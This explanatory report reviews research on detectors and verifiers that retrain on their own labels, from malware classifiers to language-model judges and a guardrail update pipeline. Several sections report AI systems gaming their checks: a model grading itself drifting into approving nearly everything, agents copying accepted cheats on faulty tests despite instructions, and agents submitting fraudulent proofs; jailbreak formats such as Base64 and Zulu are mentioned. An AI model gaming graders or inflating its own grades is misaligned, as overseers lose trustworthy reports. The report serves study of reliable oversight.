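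MORPH and ADAPT, which both try to avoid self-poisoning, treat "malware" and "harmless" verdicts differently. Malware writers try to make their programs look harmless, but developers of harmless programs have no reason to imitate malware. So when the detector is unsure, a "malware" verdict is still often right, and is more likely to be right than a "harmless" one.

MORPH takes a random sample of the programs that the detector labels as malware with a probability above 0.6. It then adds an equal number of the programs that the detector most confidently labels as harmless. ADAPT sets a separate cutoff for each class. On one set of Android apps, the best cutoffs were 0.96 to 0.98 for "harmless" and 0.63 to 0.70 for "malware", depending on the type of classifier. Programs that fall below the cutoff stay out of that month's training.

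ADAPT also moves each class's cutoff towards the detector's average confidence in that class. Suppose the base cutoff for malware is 0.70 and the new cutoff is halfway between that and the average. When the average is 0.90, the new cutoff is 0.80. If malware changes and the average falls to 0.70, the cutoff also falls to 0.70, and more of the changed programs enter the training set. ADAPT also trains the detector on blends of pairs of programs, with their labels blended in the same proportions, which makes the detector's confidence a better guide to whether its verdict is right.

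The table shows the results on five data sets for one common type of classifier, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Test data | Miss rate, no retraining | Self-labels | True labels | False alarm rate, no retraining | Self-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 65.6% | 56.6% | 41.2% | 0.66% | 0.24% | 0.52% |
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 42.7% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 0.97% | 2.26% | 0.67% |
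| Windows programs, 2020 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 0.21% |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 11.4% | 8.7% | 10.1% | 3.58% | 4.45% | 3.46% |
| PDF files, 2012 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.14% | 0.10% | 0.09% |

The miss rate fell on all five datasets. Self-labels beat true labels on the 2018 Windows programs, probably because the true-label comparison left out ADAPT's other training techniques. But on the first set of Android apps the detector still missed more than half of the malware, and on the second its false alarm rate more than doubled. The lenient cutoff for malware explains the false alarms. Harmless apps entered the training set labelled as malware much more often than malware entered labelled as harmless, and this got worse after about four years.

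An operator who checks language model answers could copy this approach by requiring more confidence to label an answer "sound" than to label it "faulty". That seems sensible if faulty answers tend to look sound, as they might after many rounds of retries and prompt selection. But it would also add false alarms, which are the errors least likely to be discovered.

### How much depends on the original labels?

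Both systems keep the original human-labelled programs in the training set. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi tested a version that dropped them after the first round and retrained only on its own labels. On the 2013–2018 apps, this version did slightly better than no retraining for the first 18 months. Over a longer period, its average F1 score was 61.2, compared with 66.5 for a detector that was never retrained. A short trial could therefore miss the harm that this kind of self-training does later.

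Other self-training methods failed worse on the same data. Adaptive Random Forest, which updates itself one case at a time and doesn't revisit the original data, ended up flagging 92% of harmless programs in the 2018 Windows set and missing 80% of malicious files in the PDF set.

Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, avoid passing self-labels from one month to the next. Their system starts again each month from the original labelled programs and the newest unlabelled ones:

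1. It trains a model on both sets together, looking for features that the old and new programs share and that still separate the classes.
2. The model labels the new programs.
3. The system keeps a label only if the model is at least 95% confident and the program resembles others with the same label.
4. A new detector learns from the original labels and the labels that remain.

The filter in the third step raised label accuracy from 79.8% to 88.2% and kept 61% of the programs. Li and Bertino tested the system on Windows malware from July to December 2024, when 35% to 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared in the previous month's data. The best version averaged 82% accuracy, 7.6 to 12.6 points above detectors without updates and 2.8 to 4 points below detectors that learned from true labels. The harmless programs had no dates, so the test covered drift only in malware.

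The system did much worse at sorting programs into seven malware families and a harmless class, with an accuracy of 52.9%. Three of the families had fewer than 60 new examples each. Accuracy was noticeably higher for classes with at least 244, although that threshold comes from a single data set.

Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues give a likely reason why the number of variants in a new malware family matters. If there are many, the detector may recognise a few, and correct labels for those help it learn the rest. If it recognises none, the whole family is left out of the training set or enters it labelled as harmless. Self-training can therefore help a detector recognise more cases of a new fault only if it already recognises some.

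### Can a detector learn new attacks without forgetting old ones?

Retraining can also make a detector worse at what it already does well. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. The system measures how far each prompt lies from the original training data and updates itself when the distance is large enough. The update changes only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

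The team tested ten kinds of jailbreak, including harmful requests written in Zulu or in Base64, which encodes text as letters and numbers. The system received examples one at a time and was then tested on 50 others of the same kind. It typically reached its best detection rate after two updates. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85, whereas retraining all the model's parameters lowered it to 80. When a single model learned all ten kinds in sequence, it detected every test attack.

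This is good evidence that small updates limit forgetting, but it doesn't test the effect of wrong self-labels. The updates used only about 490 known attacks, all of which the system had already recognised as unusual. The reported precision implies that the system also classed about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts as unusual, but the updates included none of these. In real use, they would include some, possibly with the wrong label.

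The test also included no harmless prompts in the unusual formats. A detector that learned to flag everything in Zulu would have scored perfectly on the Zulu prompts, even though it would also block harmless questions in Zulu.

### Why gradual change helps

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed mathematically why slow drift is easier to follow. They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts American high school portraits by gender. Trained on portraits from 1905 to 1935, it was 98% accurate on others from those years, but only 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised accuracy on them to 77%. Self-training in steps through the intervening years, with each classifier labelling the next group of portraits, raised it to 84%.

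*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes each step as

*h*ₜ = the classifier *f* that minimises Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *h*ₜ₋₁(*x*)),

where the sum runs over the new cases *x* and ℓ measures disagreement. The only labels come from the previous classifier, *h*ₜ₋₁. If the cases have moved only a little, most of those labels are right, and the new classifier can place its boundary where the cases now are.

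Kumar and colleagues limit how much worse one step can make a classifier. Their measure of loss is never smaller than the error rate. With unlimited data,

new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − *ρR*) × old loss + *α*\*.

Here *ρ* is the furthest cases move in one step, and 1/*R* is the target margin in training between the cases and the boundary. *α*\* is the lowest loss any classifier of this type could reach on the new cases. The result holds only if *ρ* is smaller than 1/*R* and the proportions of the two classes stay the same.

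If the cases move by half the margin and *α*\* is zero, the multiplier is 4. A classifier with a loss of 0.1% is then guaranteed to have a loss of at most 0.4% after one step, 1.6% after two, 6.4% after three and 25.6% after four. Real losses may be far smaller, but the paper also constructs a case in which the loss grows exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Gradual change alone therefore doesn't make self-training safe over many rounds.

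A classifier already agrees with the labels it has just assigned, so retraining on them need not change it unless some constraint is added. Limiting the size of its weights pushes it toward a boundary with a wide margin. Without this limit, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% on the portraits and from 88% to 46% on gradually rotated handwritten digits. The proof also requires firm labels, such as "sound" or "faulty", instead of probabilities.

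A slow rise in the share of unfamiliar inputs doesn't count as gradual change here. When Kumar and colleagues slowly increased the share of images from the final period, gradual self-training didn't help, because each new image differed from the earlier ones as much as if they had all arrived at once. Similarly, if the property company bought a hotel chain, questions about franchise agreements might rise from 1% to 30% of all questions over a year, but even the first ones would be very different from those the detector had handled before.

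### When a bias stays small and when it grows

A detector can also settle into a bias when its inputs don't change. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a model repeatedly retrained on a growing mixture of human labels and its own. They tracked how often it assigned a particular label compared with how often people did.

Their example is a set of photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors. Nothing in the pictures shows which is which, so the most accurate strategy is to label everyone a nurse. If those labels enter the next training set, the share of nurses rises. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses makes more individual mistakes but keeps the overall proportion. The majority rule in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs worked like the first strategy on unfamiliar faults.

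Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the model's labels have nearly the same proportions as its training data. Let *δ* be the largest difference that one round of training introduces. If each round adds *m* human labels and *k* model labels, the total bias never exceeds

*δ*(*m* + *k*) / *m*.

When 80% of the new labels come from the model, the limit is 5*δ*, so a difference of one percentage point can grow to at most five points, however many rounds follow. With no new human labels, *m* is zero and the formula gives no limit.

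Their experiments include a stable case and an unstable one. In a set of images where half show dogs, a classifier went through 90 rounds with 80% of labels coming from the model. The share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points, and its accuracy improved by 1.6 points because it had more data. The unstable case used photographs of activities such as cooking, in which 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model already labelled 90% as female, a difference of 20 points, so the limit was 5 × 20 = 100 points, which excludes no possible outcome. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% as female, and the figure was still 95% when humans supplied half of the new labels.

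The formula assumes that the inputs don't drift and that the human labels come from a representative sample of cases. It also concerns only proportions, so a detector could flag the right share of answers and still flag the wrong ones.

### An equation for two kinds of error

Simple rules can also correct a detector's labels before it learns from them. In 2010, Kalal, Matas and Mikolajczyk introduced one such method, P-N learning, for following an object through a video. The object moves smoothly between frames, which helps to find places where the detector missed it. It can also be in only one place at a time, which helps to identify false detections.

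A contract system could use similar rules. A lease has only one notice period at a time, so if the detector has passed both "sixty days" and "ninety days" for the same lease, at least one is a false pass. But a rule for choosing between them will sometimes reject the right one.

Let *F* be the number of false passes among the labels and *A* the number of false alarms. In each round, one rule finds a share *r* of the false passes and relabels them as faulty. For every correct change, it also wrongly relabels *w* sound outputs as faulty. A second rule finds a share *s* of the false alarms, and for every one it corrects, it wrongly relabels *v* faulty outputs as sound. If the retrained detector reproduces the corrected labels, the next round begins with

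*F*′ = (1 − *r*)*F* + *vsA*

*A*′ = *wrF* + (1 − *s*)*A*.

The four coefficients form a matrix that turns one round's errors into the next round's. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which certain combinations of the two errors grow or shrink in each round. Both kinds of error disappear over time only if all the eigenvalues have magnitude less than one.

Suppose the labels start with 32 false passes and 40 false alarms, and that each rule finds half of the errors it targets. In the stable case, four out of five changes are correct, so *v* and *w* are 0.25 and the eigenvalues are 0.625 and 0.375. In the unstable case, two out of five are correct, so *v* and *w* are 1.5 and the eigenvalues are 1.25 and −0.25.

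| Round | Stable: false passes | Stable: false alarms | Unstable: false passes | Unstable: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 32 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| 1 | 21 | 24 | 46 | 44 |
| 2 | 14 | 15 | 56 | 57 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 70 | 70 |

The rules find the same share of errors in both cases but create different numbers of new ones. As long as each rule finds some errors, the equations show that errors die out if *v* × *w* is less than one. A very precise rule can therefore make up for a poor one. If the rule that restores false alarms never lets a faulty output through, *v* is zero and the errors eventually disappear however imprecise the other rule is, though false alarms may rise sharply at first.

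Without any such rule, *r* and *s* are zero and the errors don't change. The equations also assume the rates stay the same in every round. In practice, the easiest errors tend to disappear first, and the rules may be less reliable on those that remain. An operator can estimate *v* and *w* by having an expert check a sample of the changes each rule makes.

### What the favourable cases have in common

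Self-labels worked best where the first detector was already good and could recognise at least part of what was new. Piet and colleagues lost most of the benefit when they started with a weaker detector, and Li and Bertino had poor results for families with few examples. In the theoretical work, a small initial error also keeps later errors within useful limits.

Labels from outside the detector contributed to nearly every lasting success. MORPH, ADAPT, LFreeDA and the jailbreak detector all kept their original human labels, and Taori and Hashimoto's guarantee requires new ones in every round. Gradual self-training uses no human labels after the start, and its errors can grow exponentially. A modest number of well-chosen labels may improve a detector more than many self-labels. When Alam and colleagues had experts label the 50 most uncertain Android apps each month, ADAPT's self-labels added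 less than one point to the F1 score.

Studies agree less about which self-labels to use. Piet and colleagues got their best results by using all of them. LFreeDA discards doubtful labels, while MORPH deliberately keeps doubtful malware labels. These choices are compatible once we consider how often each kind of label is wrong. Nearly all the labels in Piet and colleagues' jailbreak study were right, so filtering could do little to improve them, whereas a fifth of LFreeDA's initial labels were wrong.

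Kumar and colleagues require firm labels, while Taori and Hashimoto show that firm labels can amplify a bias, but the two theories consider different cases. Firm labels help when nearly every case has a clear answer that the detector can find, because they remove needless doubt. When the detector's information can't settle the answer, they turn a slight majority into a certainty. A detector of faulty answers is likely to meet both situations. Wrong dates and missing citations are examples of the first, and overlooked amendments are an example of the second.

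The working systems also had an advantage over the full loop because they could train on flagged cases as well as passed ones, so they kept examples of both classes. The jailbreaks came from an archive and the malware from historical collections, so the new cases in these experiments did not change in response to the detector's verdicts. In a loop that retries flagged answers and favours prompts that pass, the detector's gaps influence what it sees next, so drift could be faster and more likely to produce the faults the detector already misses.

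## What happens when the generator and the detector adapt to each other?

A generator and a detector can improve together if both learn from a signal other than the detector's approval. Executed tests and known answers work well, and even comparing competing answers can help. If the system is optimized only for approval, the detector may become more lenient, or the answers may shift toward errors it misses. Either change raises the pass rate, so a rising pass rate alone doesn't show that the answers are improving.

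### Three causes of a rising pass rate

In the earlier example, 78% of outputs passed. If 84% pass some months later, any of three changes could explain the rise, even if the false alarm rate has stayed at 5%.

| Change | Fault rate | Miss rate | Pass rate | Faults among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 20% | 10% | 78% | 2.6% |
| The answers improve | 13% | 10% | 84% | 1.5% |
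| The detector becomes more lenient | 20% | 40% | 84% | 9.5% |
| The answers move into the detector's blind spots | 20% | 40% | 84% | 9.5% |

The last two rows have the same numbers but different causes, which rerunning the detector on answers from months ago could distinguish. If the detector had become more lenient, it would pass more of those old answers than before. If newer answers were passing because they fell into its blind spots, it would judge the old ones as it did before.

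New prompts alone can improve the answers or move them into the detector's blind spots, as the keyword mimicry in Wahi's system showed, but they can't make the detector more lenient. None of the three changes requires new generator *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. But training the weights can improve the answers more or move them further into the blind spots, and an operator can't read weights as easily as a prompt. Training also creates a new danger when one model both writes and judges, because a single update can change both the answers and the detector.

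When experiments let both the generator and the detector adapt, most train the generator's weights, usually by reinforcement learning. The generator writes several answers, the detector scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The results apply only by inference to a loop that changes prompts and retrains the detector, where the effects may be weaker.

### Does training against a faulty detector multiply its errors?

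Researchers disagree about whether training amplifies a model's faults. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two groups of findings. In the first, the trained model mostly keeps the faults it had before training, and detector errors of up to 20% change the result by no more than one point compared with training on a clean detector. In the second, training amplifies exploits, including some that began with a small amount of contaminated data. The paper's own comparisons with untrained models support the view that false passes, the faulty outputs a detector accepts, come from faults the model had before training.

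Part of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of error the detector makes. Random errors mainly slow learning down, because they don't favor any particular fault, while a consistent gap rewards the same fault every time. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model against each of several detectors with specific, deliberate defects, while an exact checker scored every output without influencing the training. Compared with training on exact scores, one overly lenient detector lowered true performance in every repeated run, and another lenient one lowered it even more.

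The operator of such a system would see only the detector's scores. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives, for a simplified form of training, when those scores rise while correctness falls. This happens when the model increasingly produces errors that the detector accepts.

### A model that grades its own answers

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of a detector becoming lenient. They trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, to follow instructions with several requirements. Another model first turned each instruction into a checklist. For example, a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel" becomes three yes-or-no questions. In the basic version of the method, an answer that meets two of the three requirements earns partial credit, a reward of 2/3.

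A detector then answers the checklist questions. When Command R7B acted as its own detector, using the same weights to write the responses and check them, its score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps. IFEval is a test of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly. Dash and colleagues call this failure *always-yes collapse* because the detector ends up approving nearly every item.

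They give two reasons for it. The model tends to be overconfident about the kinds of answer it finds easiest to write, so it makes the same errors as a writer and as a judge. The two roles also share weights, so training can raise the reward by changing either the writing or the judging. If an answer about Paris contains the word "travel", the model can learn to leave the word out, or it can learn to answer "yes" when asked whether the word is absent. Both raise the reward from 2/3 to 1, so the training does not favour the honest solution.

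*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) formalizes a model's incentive to inflate its own grades. If a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, a dishonest perfect grade earns more than any honest lower one, whatever the quality of the answer.

The table compares different detectors. The runs had different lengths, so small differences mean little.

| What judged the answers during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
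|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A separate, unchanging copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B, a stronger separate model | 500 | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| Exact rules | 500 | 88.9% |

The separate copy was just as weak a judge as the model that collapsed, but its weights stayed fixed, and training with it neither helped nor hurt. A weak detector therefore doesn't explain the collapse by itself.

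A separate detector also doesn't have to be very accurate. On the starting model's answers, gpt-oss-20B missed 28% of the violated requirements, yet training with it raised the score by ten points. The checklist helped, since the score reached only 80.8% when the same model gave a single verdict on the whole answer. With the larger gpt-oss-120B, a single verdict worked about as well as a checklist.

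### How well did the safeguards work?

To keep the self-grading model stable, Dash and colleagues made several changes:

- The model judged each checklist item three or eight times, which reduced random error in the reward.
- It also trained as a detector on examples with known labels, so that its standard didn't depend only on its own answers.
- It trained on replayed examples, which were its own recent answers with self-labels. An item counted as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes said yes and as violated if at most 37.5% did. With three votes, "satisfied" therefore required all three, while two votes against were enough for "violated".
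- A penalty discouraged "yes" votes on answers that had failed at least one item.

With known labels, three votes and a strong penalty, the score rose to 74.8%. A weaker penalty raised it to 75.6%, replayed examples to 76.3% and eight votes to 77.0%. The penalty's formula also covers items that every vote approved if the answer failed on something else. The strong penalty may have done worse because it would also discourage correct approvals.

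These differences are small for a test of 541 prompts, and each could be due to chance. A bigger problem is that the stabilised runs lasted 100 steps, whereas the collapse developed over 400, so the safeguards might only delay it. They also depend on known labels, so the results don't show that a model can safely grade itself without outside help.

A loop with a separate detector lacks the direct link that caused this collapse, because no update rewards the detector for approving outputs. But an operator could recreate the link by accident. The property company would be selecting for leniency if it retrained several versions of its detector and kept the one with the highest pass rate or the fewest retries.

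### When agreement replaces correctness

Self-generated labels can also work much better than this. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems without giving them any correct answers. They started from an existing majority-vote method, in which the model solves a problem many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every solution that reaches this answer earns a reward.

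This method can give mostly correct rewards even when the label is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 8, and of 20 attempts, three give 12, one gives 8 and the other 16 are scattered over different wrong answers. The label is 12, the most common answer. The method wrongly rewards the three attempts that give 12 and fails to reward the one that gives 8, but it correctly gives the other 16 nothing, so 80% of the rewards are correct.

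Training then makes the majority answer more common. Once 15 of the 20 attempts give the answer 12 and the other five are wrong in other ways, only 25% of the rewards are correct. In the experiment, the share of correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B fell from about 95% to about 80% during training, while the share of correct labels stayed near 70%. Pan, Yan and colleagues call this the *consensus trap*. Discarding problems with a weak majority helped at first, but the benefit faded as the model's answers became consistent across attempts on nearly every problem.

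In CoVerRL, the model that writes the solutions also checks their reasoning. After the vote, it checks up to eight solutions that reached the majority answer, and the system trains on the problem only if the model approves more than half of them. To train the model as a checker, the system uses equal numbers of checks on solutions with the majority answer, which it labels "correct", and on solutions with the least common answer, which it labels "incorrect".

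The contrast is useful because the majority answer is right more often than the rarest one, so the labels favor correct solutions on average, even though many are wrong. The checking role receives the reasoning but not the vote count, so it has to learn what distinguishes the two kinds of solution. It can then apply what it has learned to a problem where the majority is wrong.

With this addition, the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%, and the share of correct rewards stayed above 90%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at checking its own solutions on MATH-500 rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. After a chance to correct its first answer, each of the three models scored 4.7 to 5.9 points higher across four benchmarks than with majority votes alone.

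The reward design is a likely reason this model didn't learn to approve everything. The model is rewarded for checking when its verdict matches a label, and half of those labels are "incorrect", so approving everything would earn only half of the available reward. Its approval also doesn't directly raise the reward for writing a solution; it only determines whether the problem stays in the training set.

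The balance between the two labels may be essential. A similar system without this balance failed in the opposite direction. It rejected nearly every solution, and its final accuracy then fell from about 45% to almost zero. That system also used a different training algorithm, so the imbalance may not be the only cause.

### Which shared errors survive?

At the end of training, CoVerRL still removed only about half of the wrong majority answers, up from 22% at the start, and it discarded about 5% of the correct ones. If the majority is right on 790 of 1,000 problems, the system keeps about 750 of those correct answers and 105 of the 210 wrong ones, so 88% of its labels are correct, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation for the start of training implies that the majority was right on about 71% of problems. The labels therefore improved both because the majority was right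 more often and because the filter removed a larger share of the wrong answers.

The filter was worse at catching errors that many attempts shared, and caught around 40% of them after 100 steps. If every attempt gives the same wrong answer, there is no minority answer to learn from.

A rare answer can also be the right one. Suppose the property company's system answers the question about the warehouse lease 20 times. Nineteen answers cite clause 14 and give ninety days, while one uses the amendment and gives sixty. CoVerRL's rule would label the ninety-day answers "correct" and the sixty-day answer "incorrect". If this happened often enough, the detector would learn to treat reliance on an amendment as a sign of a fault. The method needs the majority to be right on most questions of a given kind. That was true of these mathematics problems overall, but it may not be true of every kind of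 question a company receives.

Adding judges from other companies may not solve this. Zhou tested a panel of judges from three model families. The panel accepted an answer only if every judge approved it, but it still passed 55% of the wrong answers that a generator had learned to write by training against a single judge. Training the generator against the whole panel didn't help either.

### Should the operator freeze the detector?

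A frozen detector can't become more lenient, but it can fail to keep up with an improving generator. In CoVerRL, freezing the checking role removed the whole gain over majority votes alone. Qwen3-1.7B's final score on MATH-500 was 64.6% with the checking role frozen, 65.0% with majority votes alone, and 71.9% when both roles learned. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) likewise found that a frozen detector's error rate rose as the generator improved, whereas updating both models lowered the error rate and gave better results on five benchmarks.

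But CoVerRL's frozen detector was an untrained model that could barely tell right from wrong, so its result is weak evidence about freezing a good detector. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained their detector first. They used the fact that a model finds errors more easily when it can compare a solution with a correct one. One copy of the model wrote criticism after seeing the correct solution, and another copy learned to produce the same criticism without seeing that solution.

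They then froze the detector and trained the generator in a loop where it retried problems using the detector's feedback. The share of hard mathematics problems the generator solved on its first attempt, without feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of additional ordinary training produced no gain. Over many retries with an untrained detector, scores rose while accuracy stagnated, but solutions accepted by the trained detector became more likely to be right.

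The frozen detector was relatively safe here because the generator was rewarded only when its final answer matched the known correct one. Getting a wrong answer past the detector earned no reward. A loop that ranks prompts by pass rate lacks this protection, because wrong answers that the detector accepts raise a prompt's rank.

### A good detector on a new task

Freezing the detector also doesn't help when the task changes. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. Each model wrote four answers per question, and a frozen detector (a version of Google's Gemini) scored them. Training then made the model more likely to give the highest-scoring answer and less likely to give the lowest-scoring one.

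This worked on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. For one pairing of model and detector, accuracy rose by 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 points on questions the model hadn't trained on. Across the six pairings Lin tested on MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 points on new ones. Lin calls this *silent negative transfer* because the harm doesn't show in the results on the training questions.

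The 1.4-point fall is small, equal to about three of the 200 new questions, and two of the six pairings improved. The gap between training questions and new ones is more convincing, but much of it didn't come from the detector's errors. When Lin ordered the answers by their true correctness, accuracy still rose by only 0.8 points on new questions, compared with 6.7 on the training questions.

Lin repaired the damage with a simple filter, keeping only the pairs in which the detector gave the preferred answer a score of at least 0.9. Accuracy on new questions then averaged 1.0 point above the starting level, and the filter beat unfiltered training in all six pairings. In one analysis, filtering more strictly by the preferred answer's score raised the share of preferred answers that were right from 52% to 87%, while filtering more strictly by the difference between the two scores lowered it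 to 47%. An answer can score far above a terrible alternative and still be wrong. Lin didn't test what happens over several rounds of training.

### Keeping the detector current

These results favour updating the detector, provided that its new labels contain information from outside the loop. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. The correct labels for both tasks came from running tests on the programs. On all three coding benchmarks, the final choices were better when the detector learned from the generator's current programs than when it learned from programs written before training began. Learning to compare programs also improved the programs the model wrote, by 2.7 to 8.7 points over ordinary training.

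Even with reliable labels, the joint training could fail in two ways. The detector could score every program 0.5 and always receive half credit, so Singh and colleagues gave credit only for scores within 0.2 of the right one. The generator could also write empty programs, which are easy to recognise as wrong and so earn the model a high reward for judging. The researchers prevented this by training the detector only on pairs that contained at least one correct program. Outside labels give the detector a reliable standard, but the system may still drift towards outputs that are easy to judge.

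Training a model to be a better generator doesn't reliably make it a better detector. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems and then tested how well they judged another model's solutions. Their accuracy at judging stayed about the same for the smallest model, fell by 4.6 points for the middle one and rose by 4.4 for the largest. Training the same models only to check solutions, with labels from known answers, improved all three models' judgment and made them about as good at solving problems as direct training did.

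*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares three detectors under deliberate attack by a search program, which made small changes to a solution for 250 steps and always moved to the version the detector scored highest. Against a sound detector, the solution's true quality reached 0.869. Against a frozen learned detector, the search found a weakness within about 15 steps, and true quality stayed at 0.178. When the learned detector was corrected against real outcomes in every round, true quality reached 0.297 and was still rising. These corrections stopped the search from holding on to inflated scores, but they couldn't make a simple detector sound.

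Retraining the detector on accepted outputs it labeled itself gives it current examples, but not the outside labels that made these updates useful. This may be worse than leaving the detector alone. *What Is Missing* (2026) hypothesizes that a fixed judge, even a weaker one, may give steadier results than a changing one.

Whichever choice the operator makes, old measurements of the detector become less reliable. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of detectors for robots, notes that error-rate guarantees hold for a fixed robot controller but weaken once someone trains the controller against the detector.

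### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

A false pass can also change later outputs without any training if the generator can read what the detector accepted. This happens when an operator puts accepted answers in the prompt as good examples, or when several AI agents share a record of their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied shared records in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Most of them used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

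Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong result, so a correct program always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An automatic check accepted any program that passed the visible tests, so every successful cheat was a false pass.

The table gives results from several experiments with gpt-5.6-luna.

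| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat after review by an AI model, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission to cheat. When lone agents read one sentence explaining that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had no example to copy. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. But seeing a cheat also gives agents a method. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised the number of cheaters from 4 to 12 out of 60, and adding that a teammate's version had been accepted made no further difference. This helps explain why many agents copied cheats that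 the record labelled as rejected.

The effect varied between models. With no accepted cheat in the record, 9% of gpt-4.1 agents and 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheated. With one, the shares were 86% and 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### How far does the copying spread?

Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. A fresh agent continuing from the first agent's notes alone cheated on 39%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself.

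Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always spread.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% still copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the other agents before the work is accepted.

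The experiments made cheating unusually attractive, because no honest program could pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often cheats would arise and spread in ordinary work. But they suggest that operators should be careful about what they show the generator. If the property company added "ninety days, clause 14" to its prompt as a model answer, the generator might start overlooking amendments that same day, weeks before anybody retrained the detector. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats have a lasting effect once they enter a training set.

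A similar problem arose in a Google DeepMind experiment where a group of agents wrote mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the platform automatically stored every accepted proof in a shared library. Agents that searched the library for good techniques found fraudulent proofs there.

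## What has happened in systems that update themselves in use?

So far, updating has generally helped when the labels come from something other than the detector's approval, or when the system is selective about what it keeps. The clearest live example, a guardrail made by the Chinese company Sangfor, improved over six rounds while learning from threats that people had confirmed, not from outputs it had accepted. Face recognition systems that stored every photo they accepted did slightly worse than systems that never changed. In simulations with hospital records, a model's false alarms entered the data as correct predictions, so the model got worse while appearing to improve.

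### A guardrail that learns from confirmed failures

Since April 2026, Sangfor has used an automated system called SESG to update a detector that screens prompts and answers for its customers. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. The detector is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters that labels each exchange harmful or harmless.

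An update begins when the detector has let a new kind of threat through. Some threats are new jailbreak techniques, which put a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, such as a request in classical Chinese. Others are new categories of harm in ordinary language, such as advice on betting. Sangfor's security team learns of new techniques from customers, its own attack exercises, research papers and forums. New categories mostly come from customers, but software also looks for live conversations that are very different from anything in the training data. When it finds a group of at least 30 similar conversations, the team decides whether they are a new harm, a harmless change or noise.

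No update starts until the team has confirmed the threat, described where its boundary lies and supplied at least 30 examples. The rest is automatic:

1. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new jailbreak technique, they derive rewriting rules from the team's examples and apply them to requests that staff labelled earlier, so each new example inherits a human label. For a new category, they imitate the team's examples and write harmless counterparts on the same subject.
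2. Another agent checks each label against the team's description and sends bad examples back for repair.
3. The deployed detector classifies each remaining example eight times. The system keeps every example that the detector gets wrong at least once or classifies with an average confidence of 80% or less, plus some of the easy ones.
4. A new detector learns from these examples and those of all earlier rounds. It goes live if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. Otherwise the system trains it further or writes new examples, and after a second failure people take over.

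The deployed detector's verdicts therefore affect which examples the system keeps, but not how it labels them. If the property company used this design, "ninety days, clause 14" would enter the training set only after someone had noticed the mistake, and it would be labeled as a fault.

### How the detector's errors steer the mix

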